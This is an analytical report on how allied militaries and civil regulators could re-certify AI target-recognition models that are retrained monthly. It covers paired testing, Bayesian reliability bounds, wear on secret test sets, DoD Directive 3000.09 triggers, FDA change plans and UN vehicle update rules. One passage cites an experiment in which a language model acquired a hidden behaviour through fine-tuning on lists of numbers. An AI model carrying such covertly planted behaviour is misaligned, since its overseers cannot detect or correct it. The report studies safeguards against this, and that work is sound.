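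Paired testing can extend one version's results to the next fairly directly. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where a negative flip occurs, so its failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the flip rate. Suppose June's model passed 2,995 trials without a mistake. The testers then run June's and July's models over 30,000 archived clips of buses, check only the clips on which the labels differ, and find no new mistakes. By the same formula as before, the flip rate is below 1 in 10,000. July's model therefore mislabels fewer than 1.1 buses in 1,000, with 90 per cent confidence because either of the two limits could be wrong. This works only if the archive resembles current use and neither model was trained on it. Published flip rates of several per cent also suggest that many updates would produce new mistakes in 30,000 clips, though the rate for one particular error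 could be much lower.

Safety engineers have mostly been strict about evidence from earlier versions. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts evidence from past use only for an identical system in identical conditions. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, say this can fairly be called too strict, because small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability. That view is reasonable for conventional software but harder to accept for a neural network, because retraining may change every weight.

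Littlewood and colleagues worked out what an assessor can claim when a new system replaces an old one and is probably better. Their method is a conservative form of Bayesian inference, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about a system's failure probability and revises them as test results arrive. Normally the assessor must supply a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify one for two systems at once. The conservative method requires only some belief about the old system's failure probability and a number c, the confidence that the new system is no worse. The assessor then reports the worst result given by any prior distribution consistent with those beliefs.

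Suppose the assessor knows that the old version fails once in 1,000 demands and is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse (c = 0.9). Before any tests of the new version, the worst case consistent with this is a 90 per cent chance that it is exactly as bad as the old one and a 10 per cent chance that it fails every time. The expected failure probability is then 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 1 in 10, and almost all of it comes from the 10 per cent doubt about the new version.

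Failure-free trials quickly rule out a version that always fails. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system's failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the replacement is no worse, 1,000 failure-free trials bring the replacement's worst-case failure probability down to 1.04 in 1,000. More testing hardly helps after that. A cautious assessor can't get below 1 in 1,000, because the old system may be only just better than that and the new one may be no better than the old.

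Better knowledge of the old system lowers the floor on the worst-case figure for the new one. The next table uses another of Littlewood and colleagues' examples, in which the assessor has a full probability distribution for the old system's failure rate, with an average of about 999 failures per million demands. The entries are worst-case expected failures per million demands for the new system.

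| Clean trials of the new system | 90% confident it is no worse | 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 673 | 538 |
| 10,000 | 261 | 160 |
| 100,000 | 135 | 39 |
| Floor, however many trials | 105 | 10 |

Using the old system's record can require more testing than ignoring it. Littlewood and colleagues compared their conservative method, with a slightly different distribution for the old system, to the plain formula at 99 per cent confidence. With 90 per cent confidence that the new system was an improvement, their method needed 100,000 failure-free trials to support a claim of 114 failures per million, against 40,394 for the plain formula. With complete confidence in the improvement, it needed 100,000 trials to support a claim of 26.3 per million, against 175,000. The comparison is rough, because the plain formula gives a limit and the conservative method gives an expected value. Still,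 an assessor with 10 per cent doubt about the improvement seems to gain little from the old record.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that even an assessor who is sure the new version is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they start from the old version's distribution and update it with the new tests. That distribution does not allow for the possibility that the new version improved just enough to pass the tests while still being worse than the assessor would like.

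Littlewood and colleagues know of no case in which anyone has put a number on c, and they chose their example values arbitrarily. A developer could estimate c from its record of past updates, although even bug fixes sometimes introduce new faults. By the clean-trials formula, a developer relying on that record alone would need 29 successful updates in a row to support a 90 per cent success rate with 95 per cent confidence, which would take nearly two and a half years at one update a month. A 99 per cent success rate would require 299 updates, or about 25 years. In both cases, somebody would have to know for certain that each update had been an improvement.

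Beyond a certain point, a longer record for the old version can increase the number of tests the new version needs. In calculations for a target of 1 failure in 100 million, Salako and colleagues found that this point came at around 460 to 530 million failure-free trials of the old version. A nearly perfect predecessor is hard to match, and the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out a poor successor to an excellent system. They also found that if confidence in the improvement is lower than confidence that each version meets its design goal, raising it somewhat may make no difference. Salako and Muhammad continue work on the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), which derives the worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

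For a recognition model retrained every month, earlier test results are a weak substitute for new trials. They become useful when the authority has specific reason to believe that the latest update did no harm, and a large paired test is probably the best way to establish that.

### How a secret test set wears out

A secret test set becomes less reliable if an authority runs every update through it, even if nobody leaks a picture. Authorities will be tempted to reuse one because labelled footage is expensive. Suppose a developer submits twenty candidate models, each of which would be right on exactly 90 per cent of vehicles in the field. On a set of 1,000 vehicles, luck typically moves a score by about one point. If the candidates' errors are unrelated, the best will score around 91.8 per cent, and the developer will keep that one and build next month's candidates from it. After a few rounds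 the scores will have risen, but the model may be no better at identifying vehicles in the field.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, warns that once information from a test set reaches the developer, the set "can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". It calls this problem adaptive overfitting. Another textbook, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), describes how large the gap between test accuracy and true accuracy can get in the worst case. If a developer fixes k models before seeing any scores, the gap can grow with the square root of log k. If each model depends on earlier scores, it can grow with the square root of k. Going from 12 scored models to 120 would widen the first gap by about 40 per cent and more than triple the second. The gap will probably be smaller if the developer isn't trying to exploit the scores.

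Testing each update on fresh data solves the problem but requires many labelled cases. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total number of cases for T updates as T × ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²), where ε is the permitted error in the measured accuracy and δ is the risk of exceeding it at any point. For twelve updates a year, an error of one percentage point and a 5 per cent risk, the total is about 370,000 labelled vehicles. The formula is deliberately conservative, but labelling even a fraction of that number would occupy a large team of analysts. New footage also has the advantage of showing the current season and the enemy's current equipment.

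The remedy that needs less test data is to tell the developer less. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) considers a tester who reports only whether an update passed. The developer's possible choices then form a tree: one first submission, two possible second submissions depending on the answer, four third ones, and so on. With one submission a month, the tree holds 4,095 possible models after twelve months, however the developer reacts to the results. An authority can divide its 5 per cent risk among all of them and apply the clean-trials formula. For the limit of 1 mislabelled bus in 1,000, one set of about 11,300 buses would then last all year, whereas collecting a new set each month would take 65,736. The paper also develops more refined procedures intended to work with smaller samples.

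It is hard to tell developers only whether a system passed, however, because an engineer who hears only "fail" cannot tell whether the trouble was dusk, snow or a new type of bus. If an examiner mentions that it was mostly dusk, the calculation no longer holds. It might be sensible to give developers full results on a separate set of footage for diagnosis, and report only pass or fail on the certifying set.

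### "The new version passed the old tests"

If July's model labels June's 2,995 buses without a mistake, the developer might argue that the old certificate still holds because the new version passed the old tests. That argument depends on several unstated premises.

Rerunning the old version's tests on an updated model assumes that the tested model is the one that will fly. If engineers test the new weights on a large computer and then convert them for the aircraft's processor, or if a crew later changes the confidence threshold, the result belongs to a slightly different system. Rerunning the tests also assumes that they are new to the model. Labelled footage is scarce, so the old test clips could easily end up in the new version's training data, and a clean score would then show mainly that the network had memorised them.

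The old tests must also match the current job, and they may not if the season has changed or an ally flies in other conditions. They may also fail to cover the reason for the update. If the British retrained the model to recognise a new rocket launcher, June's footage contains no launchers, so July's model could pass every old test while misclassifying each launcher as a truck.

The pass mark also matters. A new version that makes no errors on 2,995 buses has no negative flips (cases the previous version got right and the new one gets wrong) on those buses. But June's model and July's model could both score 90 per cent overall on tanks while failing under different camouflage, so that pass mark allows many negative flips.

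If all these premises are true, the developer has a good case, but it differs from the one stated. July's model has passed 2,995 valid trials of its own, which would justify the same confidence if June's model had never existed. Those trials are evidence for certifying July's model, but the existing certificate names June's file. Someone with authority has to sign for July's file, unless the original signature already covered any later version that passed a specified test.

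## Which changes should reopen a certificate

An authority can't investigate every update from the beginning, so it needs a re-qualification trigger, a rule for which changes to a system, its data or its use require new testing or approval. Aviation authorities have long had one for aircraft. Under EMAR 21 and the European civil rules it is based on (Part 21), a design change is major if it appreciably affects weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operating characteristics or anything else relevant to airworthiness, and minor otherwise.

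Who approves a change depends on its class. A company whose design procedures the authority has vetted can usually approve a minor change itself, but the authority must approve a major one. If a redesign is so extensive that the authority would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the company must apply for a new type certificate. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, also separate minor changes from major ones.

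### Why counting changes fails

The aviation rule depends on a change's effects, but engineers usually predict those effects from what they altered. If they redesign a bracket, for example, they can calculate the loads on it. EASA's guidance on Part 21 takes a similar approach to software. A change to the code of a program at either of the two most critical levels is major, unless it only moves a parameter within a range the company has already verified.

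Retraining does not qualify for that exception because nobody has verified a range for a neural network's weights, though a developer might argue that they are all parameters. Engineers can test a fuel-warning threshold at both ends of its range and at several points between. But even 100 weights with only two possible values each have about 10³⁰ combinations, and a vision model has far more weights.

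Counting the changes doesn't help either, because the count doesn't predict how many tanks the recognition model will miss. When the developer retrains the model, every weight may change while the code stays the same, so the system can look entirely new or unchanged depending on what is counted.

A large change to the model's file can have no effect. If an engineer reorders the units within a layer and moves their connections with them, much of the file changes but the network performs the same calculation. Raising the model's reporting threshold changes only one number, but the model then stops reporting some real tanks to the crew.

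### What Directive 3000.09 reopens

*DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, has separate triggers for new tests and for new approval by senior officials. It does not bind allies. It covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

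If an American unit put the recognition model on an armed drone whose operator picks every target, the drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon, because the definition includes systems that identify targets or point them out to operators. The directive's testing rules would apply, but the drone would not need the senior review. If the unit instead flew the model on an unarmed drone and passed the labels to an artillery battery, the directive, which excludes unarmed platforms, would not cover the drone.

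Under the testing trigger, any change made after initial operational testing must undergo "appropriate" verification, validation and T&E to ensure that critical safety features "have not been degraded". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this work. Testers should use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, and they must identify any new operating states. The service that owns the weapon must also arrange monitoring to catch changes in the design or the operating environment that call for more tests. This monitoring matters for drift, since snow or welded cages could require new tests even if the weights have not changed.

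The word "any" makes the testing trigger broad, but how broad depends on what counts as a critical safety feature, which the directive's glossary does not define. An abort command is clearly one, and testers can try it after each update. The recognition model's tendency not to label buses as tanks is equally important for safety, but it is a property of the whole network and can't be tested quickly. If it counts as a safety feature, every retraining needs thousands of trials; otherwise, the developer could satisfy the rule by showing that the abort command still works.

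The approval trigger applies to autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. There are exceptions, including certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision. A modified version of an approved weapon needs both approvals again if any of five things "substantially differ" from before, so as to put it outside the scope of the earlier approval:

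- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operating environments
- its intended targets
- the countermeasures expected from an adversary

Four of these concern what the weapon will face or be asked to do. They would cover an update that let an anti-tank weapon also target rocket launchers, or one meant to adapt it from farmland to the Arctic. The first, a change to the algorithm, is harder to apply to a neural network. A lawyer could argue that retraining does not change the algorithm, because the network has the same layers and the developer trained it by the same method. An engineer could reply that new weights make it a different algorithm, since the same picture may now get a different label. The Department of Defense does not define "algorithm" or give a figure for a substantial difference.

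Whether an update needs a new review therefore depends heavily on the scope of the first approval. If officials approved a weapon "with the model trained in June", a model trained in July would probably fall outside the approval. If they approved it "with an image classifier that meets the following accuracy", the approval might cover years of retraining. A working group can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks it to, so the organisation that wants the update makes the first judgement. With aircraft, too, the company usually proposes how its own change should be classified.

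The directive also requires reviewers to verify, before a weapon is fielded, that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, because a weapon with a known fault is dangerous until the fault is fixed. But each correction is itself a change, so the testing trigger applies to it too.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't cover the testing rules, which are in a different part of the directive. A provision of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that the provision doesn't require another notice if the department later extends the waiver.

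### Whether a neural network has a state transition matrix

Once a weapon has been through operational testing, the directive's strongest demand is that changes to its "state transition matrix" may require repeating that testing on the whole system. The Department of Defense defines this as a matrix that characterises a system's ability to move from one operating state to another. Engineers can write the matrix down for conventional software. The table shows one for an imaginary armed drone with four modes.

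| From | To standby | To searching | To tracking | To firing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standby** | – | Yes | No | No |
| **Searching** | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| **Tracking** | Yes | Yes | – | If the operator consents |
| **Firing** | Yes | No | Yes | – |

If an update let the drone go straight from searching to firing, one entry in the matrix would change from "no" to "yes". This small change could have terrible consequences, and comparing the matrices from before and after the update would reveal it immediately.

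Retraining the recognition model changes none of these entries. In its simplest form, the model takes in a picture and outputs labels. It stores nothing from the previous picture, and the modes belong to the ordinary software around it. July's model could label buses very differently from June's while the drone's matrix stayed the same.

An operating state is defined as any variable or vector that reflects the system's status, so an engineer could also treat all the numbers the network computes while processing one picture as the state. But a network with 100 units, each either on or off, would have about 10³⁰ states. Its matrix would need about 10⁶⁰ entries, so nobody could fill it in, let alone compare two versions of it.

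A third option keeps the four modes but replaces "yes" and "no" with probabilities. The entry for searching to tracking might then record how often the drone starts tracking a bus as if it were a tank, perhaps once in 2,000 buses with June's model and once in 900 with July's. This matrix would be useful, but it is a table of test results. Almost every retraining would change its entries slightly, and the directive doesn't set how much change is acceptable.

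The matrix works as a trigger for changes to the software that controls the modes, and authorities should keep it for that, but they need a different trigger for changes to the network. Systems built on language models are harder still, because an agent's next step can depend on everything it has read, and it may have no fixed list of modes unless engineers build one around it.

### The revision ordered in 2026

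On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. On 24 July, while the update was still pending, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions without rewriting them. The deadline has passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, which leaves the 2023 text as the public one.

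The most important change for certification could be to the directive's scope. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a missile, although the software that directs it may choose the target. It proposes treating that software as a weapon system too if it can select and engage targets without a human operator. An update to a brigade's targeting software could then require senior review even if nobody had altered a drone or gun. Under the narrower reading, the department might replace the software that chooses targets without any review.

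The memorandum also sets its own trigger for changes by suppliers. The departments and agencies it covers must ensure that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. A supplier could not secretly replace a language model under the same version name if the replacement counted as material, but the memorandum doesn't define that term. The White House gives allies no matching right to be told. If Estonian staff used the same American service, the US government would have to approve a new model, but the Estonian government might not know about it beforehand.

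Congress may put some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would codify the directive's review process and set testing criteria. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This would help with triggers based on how a system behaves in service, because the evidence for them is otherwise scattered among units. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. Both drafts dated from June, and Liang was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would become law.

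### Other American, British and international rules

The directive leaves the details of retesting to the operational test office, which issued *DoD Manual 5000.101* in December 2024. The manual sets procedures for operational and live-fire testing, and it covers AI-enabled systems as well as autonomous ones. This broader scope suits a recognition model, which may never select a target by itself. However, Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers for a trigger that requires them to examine every update.

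The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) may make the passage of time a trigger for reassessment. It requires the Defense Department to write a standard framework for assessing its AI models, including "time periods for validating" them. That phrase could mean how long a validation lasts before it must be repeated, or only how long testers have to carry it out. The framework is due by 1 June 2027, and the department must finish assessing its major AI systems by 1 January 2028. A model retrained monthly would go through about two dozen versions between the law's enactment and that second date.

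The recognition model might not be on the list, because a major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year, and a few drone crews and analysts could fall short of that. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful models could be left off for the same reason, since the department may give them to only a few people. They also note that Congress set no performance thresholds. Congress did require procedures for using assessments by other US government agencies, but the section contains nothing about assessments by allied ones.

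Britain's nearest equivalent is JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI. It applies throughout a system's life and puts a named senior officer in each part of the ministry in charge of responsible AI. According to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, the directive's standard for human involvement is "appropriate human oversight", and version 1.1 dates from 13 November 2024. The American directive has a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". An update can affect both oversight and judgment. If a better model makes mistakes so rarely that analysts stop checking its labels, human oversight has decreased, but an authority that looked only at test scores would miss this.

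Many allies have also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. It is not legally binding, and its more than fifty endorsers include Britain and Estonia. Under the declaration, states should use processes such as monitoring to ensure that critical safety features "have not been degraded" in AI that learns by itself or receives continuous updates. The wording is almost the same as in Directive 3000.09 and has the same gap, because each state decides what a critical safety feature is. Two allies could therefore both honour the declaration in good faith and still disagree about whether July's model needs new tests.

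The European Union has a much more numerical test for civil use. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose AI model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²³ arithmetic operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most capable class of models. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no allied force has to follow this test.

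The European threshold would make a poor military trigger because the amount of computation used to change a model indicates little about how far its behaviour has moved. In Clarke and colleagues' experiment, Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 105,000 lists of numbers. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Computation for a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the European threshold would be a third of that, about 12 trillion. Even if every list had been 1,000 tokens long, one pass through them would have used less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission was deciding who must document a model, and a measure of effort is reasonable for that purpose.

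### Five kinds of trigger

These rules use five kinds of evidence that something has changed. Each can miss a dangerous change and can also require work for a harmless one, as the table shows for the recognition model and the brigade's language model.

| What sets off the trigger | A case it misses | A case where it fires needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of weights | A crew raises the reporting threshold, and the drone stops reporting half-hidden tanks | An engineer reorders the units in a layer, and every label stays the same |
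| The size of the training change | A detachment fine-tunes on 2,000 launcher pictures, and the model forgets some tanks | A supplier trains its language model at length on chemistry, and the brigade's summaries don't change |
| Measured behaviour | The model fails on video from a scratched lens, but the test footage contains none | An equally good version does badly on one test by chance |
| A new context of use | The developer retrains the model for the same mission, and it gets worse | The squadron moves to a similar landscape 100 kilometres away |
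| Elapsed time | A faulty update arrives the day after the annual review | A frozen model does the same job in unchanged conditions, and its review falls due |

A trigger based on any change to the weights is the easiest to enforce. A computer can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights file and compare it with the approved one in seconds, so nobody has to argue about whether a change is substantial. If the fingerprint covered the whole configuration, including add-on files, thresholds and prompts, it would catch most of the changes that a weights-only fingerprint misses, but it would still not detect changes in operating conditions, such as snow. The trigger would also fire after every retraining, so an authority that did a full review each time would soon be reviewing constantly.

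Measured behaviour is closest to what an authority cares about, and the authority can use it to clear harmless updates as well as catch bad ones. But if the authority compares each monthly version with the last, the risk of a false alarm by chance adds up over the year, even if performance never changes. The authority could reduce that risk by requiring a larger drop before reopening the certificate, but it would then miss more small drops unless it also used more footage.

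A trigger based on context catches problems that a test on old footage would miss, but only if someone reports that the context has changed. A move to the Arctic is easy to report because it comes with orders and a date. When enemy crews weld cages onto their tanks one at a time, the change is gradual, and a squadron might believe for weeks that its mission is the same. A fixed review date is crude, but it prompts a review even if nobody has noticed a change.

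The triggers work better in combination. For the recognition model, a changed fingerprint could require a paired test on recent footage, and the authority would reopen the certificate only if the new version lost too many of the old one's correct labels. A new theatre, a new type of target or a scheduled date would require fresh footage even if the fingerprint was unchanged. Authorities could also approve some changes in advance so they wouldn't have to decide on each routine update. They would still have to choose how many lost labels are too many and how many months can pass before fresh footage is required, and two countries may well choose differently.

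### When two allies disagree about one update

Suppose the British certificate covers later versions of the recognition model as long as each mislabels no more than 1 per cent of the vehicles the previous version labelled correctly. Estonia has approved the model's labels for use by its artillery battery, but any change to the weights ends that approval until Tallinn signs again. When the July version arrives, the British run it and the June version on footage of 5,000 vehicles. The June version labels 4,500 correctly, and the July version gets 27 of those wrong, or 0.6 per cent. The British certificate therefore remains in force, but Estonia's approval has lapsed because the weights changed.

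Both rules are reasonable, because a British analyst sees the video and can correct a bad label, while the Estonian gunners may see only a symbol on a map. But Britain and Estonia now disagree about whether the coalition has an approved system, and the answer depends on the kind of joint certificate they have.

| Arrangement | What the British drone may run | What the Estonian battery may rely on |
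|---|---|---|
| Shared certificate | June's model, until both countries agree to July's | June's labels |
| Parallel certificates | July's model | June's labels, if the drone still produces them |
| Recognition that includes the British trigger | July's model | July's labels |
| Recognition of June's version only | July's model | June's labels, if the drone still produces them |

A shared certificate in effect holds both countries to the stricter trigger, since neither can adopt an update without the other. Parallel certificates let the British update on time but leave the Estonian battery with labels it isn't allowed to use. The drone could run both models and send June's labels to the Estonians, if its processor can handle both. The British could also go back to June's model for joint missions, or send the video for an Estonian analyst to label. Whatever they choose, each label has to include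 the model version that produced it, because a battery that is allowed to trust June's model but not July's can't use a message that reads only "tank, 87 per cent".

The coalition can therefore jointly use only versions that both countries approve at the same time, and there may be none. If the British certificate switches from June's file to July's, Britain approves only July's version and Estonia only June's. The two countries would also have no version in common if Britain withdrew June's model after finding a dangerous fault. Estonia would still formally approve that model's labels, but no aircraft would produce them. A country that only receives the labels can refuse them only for itself, while the country that runs the model can withdraw it from everyone.

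Frequent updates make a gap more likely. Suppose the British release a version every 30 days and Estonia takes 45 days to approve each one. If the British retire the old version as soon as the new one arrives, the battery never has an approved label to use, because every version is gone 15 days before Tallinn signs for it. If the British keep each version available for 60 days, the battery is covered half the time. For continuous cover, they must keep each version for at least as long as the Estonian review and the interval between updates put together:

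45 + 30 = 75 days

The British would then have to maintain two or three versions at once, and half the time Estonia would be reviewing two of them simultaneously. The battery would always rely on a model between 45 and 75 days old, which could have been trained before the snow fell. Shortening the Estonian review would help with all of this, and the surest way to shorten it is for the two countries to agree beforehand on what an update may change.

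## What can stay fixed while the model changes

A certificate can stay valid through monthly retraining only if it covers something that retraining doesn't change. Britain and Estonia could certify the developer's procedure for making, testing and releasing each version of the recognition model, so that one approval covers every version produced under that procedure. They could also certify limits that separate software enforces whatever the model does. Medical and vehicle regulators already approve procedures for changing software, and the US Air Force has let experimental AI pilots fly a jet within fixed limits.

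### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* describes an alternative that Congress created in 2022. Manufacturers can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the device, and if the FDA approves both, they can make the planned changes without applying again.

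FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued in August 2025) divides a plan into three parts. The first describes the changes, which should be few and specific enough to test. It should also state how often the manufacturer will make them, whether people or software will install them, and whether every device will get the same update. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing the result and releasing it, with pass marks fixed in advance. The third is an impact assessment, in which the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

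The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original device as well as the previous version. Otherwise, a model allowed to lose one point of accuracy at each monthly update could lose twelve in a year without failing a test. If a version misses a pass mark, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan.

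A plan can't extend what the device is for. One of the FDA's examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable, with a plan that allows retraining to reduce false alarms. If the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new authorization to claim that ability, even though the change is an improvement. Changing the plan generally requires a new application too, and departing from it can make the device illegal to sell.

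Fibresolve, which looks for a lung-scarring disease in chest scans, is a real example. The FDA authorized the first version in 2024, and the second also takes account of the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients. The test had to show that the share of diseased patients found and the share of other patients cleared each fell by no more than ten percentage points. That margin is lenient, but the new version did slightly better on both measures, finding 44.6 per cent of the diseased patients, up from 41.0, and clearing 88.0 per cent of the others, up from 86.6.

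Judging from the figures, version 2 corrected eight of version 1's mistakes and made two new ones. Those two are 0.9 per cent of the 222 cases that version 1 got right, a far smaller share than in most published updates of retrained networks. This is probably because version 2 keeps the old network and combines its output with that of a new one. For patients without a lung measurement, it uses the old network alone. One weakness of this evidence is that the company had already used these 300 patients to validate version 1.

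Few AI medical devices have a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 per cent, according to Eglovitch (2026), *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in a different sample, authorized in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. Dabek and colleagues could not identify what holds manufacturers back. One possibility is that a company has to know what it will want to change before it has sold the device.

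In 2023 the FDA agreed on five principles for such plans with Health Canada and Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, and transparent, and it should cover the product's whole life. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes them as a foundation for international harmonization. But the regulators did not agree to accept one another's approvals, so a company that sells in all three countries still needs three approvals. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company also doesn't need a new assessment for changes it defined in the original one. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the law doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be.

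### Approving a carmaker's update system

Car regulation is closer to the allied problem, because many countries accept each other's approvals. Under a 1958 UN agreement, a country that applies a UN vehicle regulation accepts the type approvals that other participating countries grant under it. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extended this system to software updates.

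An approval authority first audits the carmaker's update management system, meaning its procedures for preparing, checking and delivering updates. If these are good enough, the authority issues a certificate, which lasts at most three years according to SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site. The carmaker needs this certificate before it can get a type of vehicle approved. The authority can check at any time that the carmaker still complies.

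For each update, the carmaker then records its purpose, the functions it may affect, and whether a type approval covers any of them. It also confirms that the update has passed verification and validation. If the update affects an approval, for example because the old test results "no longer cover the vehicle", the carmaker must go back to the authority. Otherwise it can release the update on its own judgement. That judgement is manageable for a change to the headlight software but much harder for a retrained neural network, because any new set of weights might make the old results irrelevant.

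The regulation also gives approved software an identification number. The manufacturer must be able to show which software versions the number covers, according to itemis, a German software company. Allies could use something similar to tell which model produced a label. If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to return to its previous state, according to the testing company UL Solutions. This protects drivers from a failed installation, but a recognition model can install correctly and still label buses as tanks.

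Countries are more cautious about recognizing the certificate for the update system than the approval of the vehicle. Meeting notes in UNECE's *UN R156* (2025) record that in September 2025 several delegations opposed automatic recognition of these certificates, while industry representatives thought it might sometimes be necessary. Germany later reported a case in which one authority had certified the update system and another had approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. UNECE's *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026) would require the same authority to issue both the certificate and the approval.

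The reluctance is understandable. Another country's engineers can retest an approved car, but a certificate for a procedure is about how a company will behave over the next three years, and its value depends on how strict the auditors were. Estonia would face the same difficulty if it had to accept a British audit of the recognition model's developer.

### Continuous authorization at the Pentagon

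The Pentagon has a comparable arrangement for software security. Before a military system goes into use on a network, an official normally has to accept its cybersecurity risk by signing an authorization to operate, which usually lasts up to three years. Since 2022 the department has had a common policy for continuous authorizations. Under these, the official examines the development team and its pipeline (the automated tools that build, scan, test and release each version), then monitors the system's security as it runs. As long as the risk stays acceptable, the team can release new versions without seeking a new authorization.

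This works for security because many of the checks are the same for every version. A pipeline can confirm that a file came from the right developer, that nobody has tampered with it and that its components have no known vulnerabilities. It could run these checks on new weights in minutes, but the official would still not know how the model labels buses. To find that out, the pipeline would need a performance test with agreed footage and an agreed pass mark.

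Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, approved an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reports that each part of the department must assess the risks of its AI capabilities, verify performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously in operation. Developers must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. That record would help an ally check an update, if the United States shared it.

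The instruction also requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. The rule seems aimed at AI that writes code, and it is unclear whether new weights from a training run would count. If they did, someone would have to review and approve every retrained version of a safety-critical model, which continuous authorization was meant to avoid.

GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth's January memorandum calls for faster "reciprocity", in which one part of the department accepts another's authorization. An American unit would then not have to repeat another's security review. Extending reciprocity to Estonia would take a separate agreement.

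### How a sound procedure can release a bad model

Even a procedure that works as designed will release some bad versions. Suppose one in ten of the developer's candidates is worse than the approved model in a way that matters, and the tests catch 80 per cent of those. The chance of releasing a bad version is then 2 per cent each month, and the chance of releasing at least one over twelve monthly updates is about 22 per cent. If that happened, the battery would receive bad labels even if Britain and Estonia had certified the procedure correctly.

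Regulators also miss faults when they examine a device themselves instead of relying on a change plan. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarizes a study of 950 FDA-authorized AI devices, 60 of which were involved in 182 recalls. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement.

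A fixed procedure tests only for the problems its writers thought of. If nobody considered that a model might rely on a scratch in the lens, every version can do so and still pass. The Pentagon's AI office has worked on this problem with outside researchers. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that a declaration of assurance must depend on continuing work to maintain it, including new validation at set times or after particular events. On that view, an authority that certifies a procedure has to keep checking that its tests still match conditions in the war.

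Developers may also want to use another AI model as the judge, since labelled footage is expensive. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. It proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update that such a judge has selected. If a second vision model labels the drone's test footage and misses the same buses under trees as the first, its labels will match the first model's errors and the update will pass.

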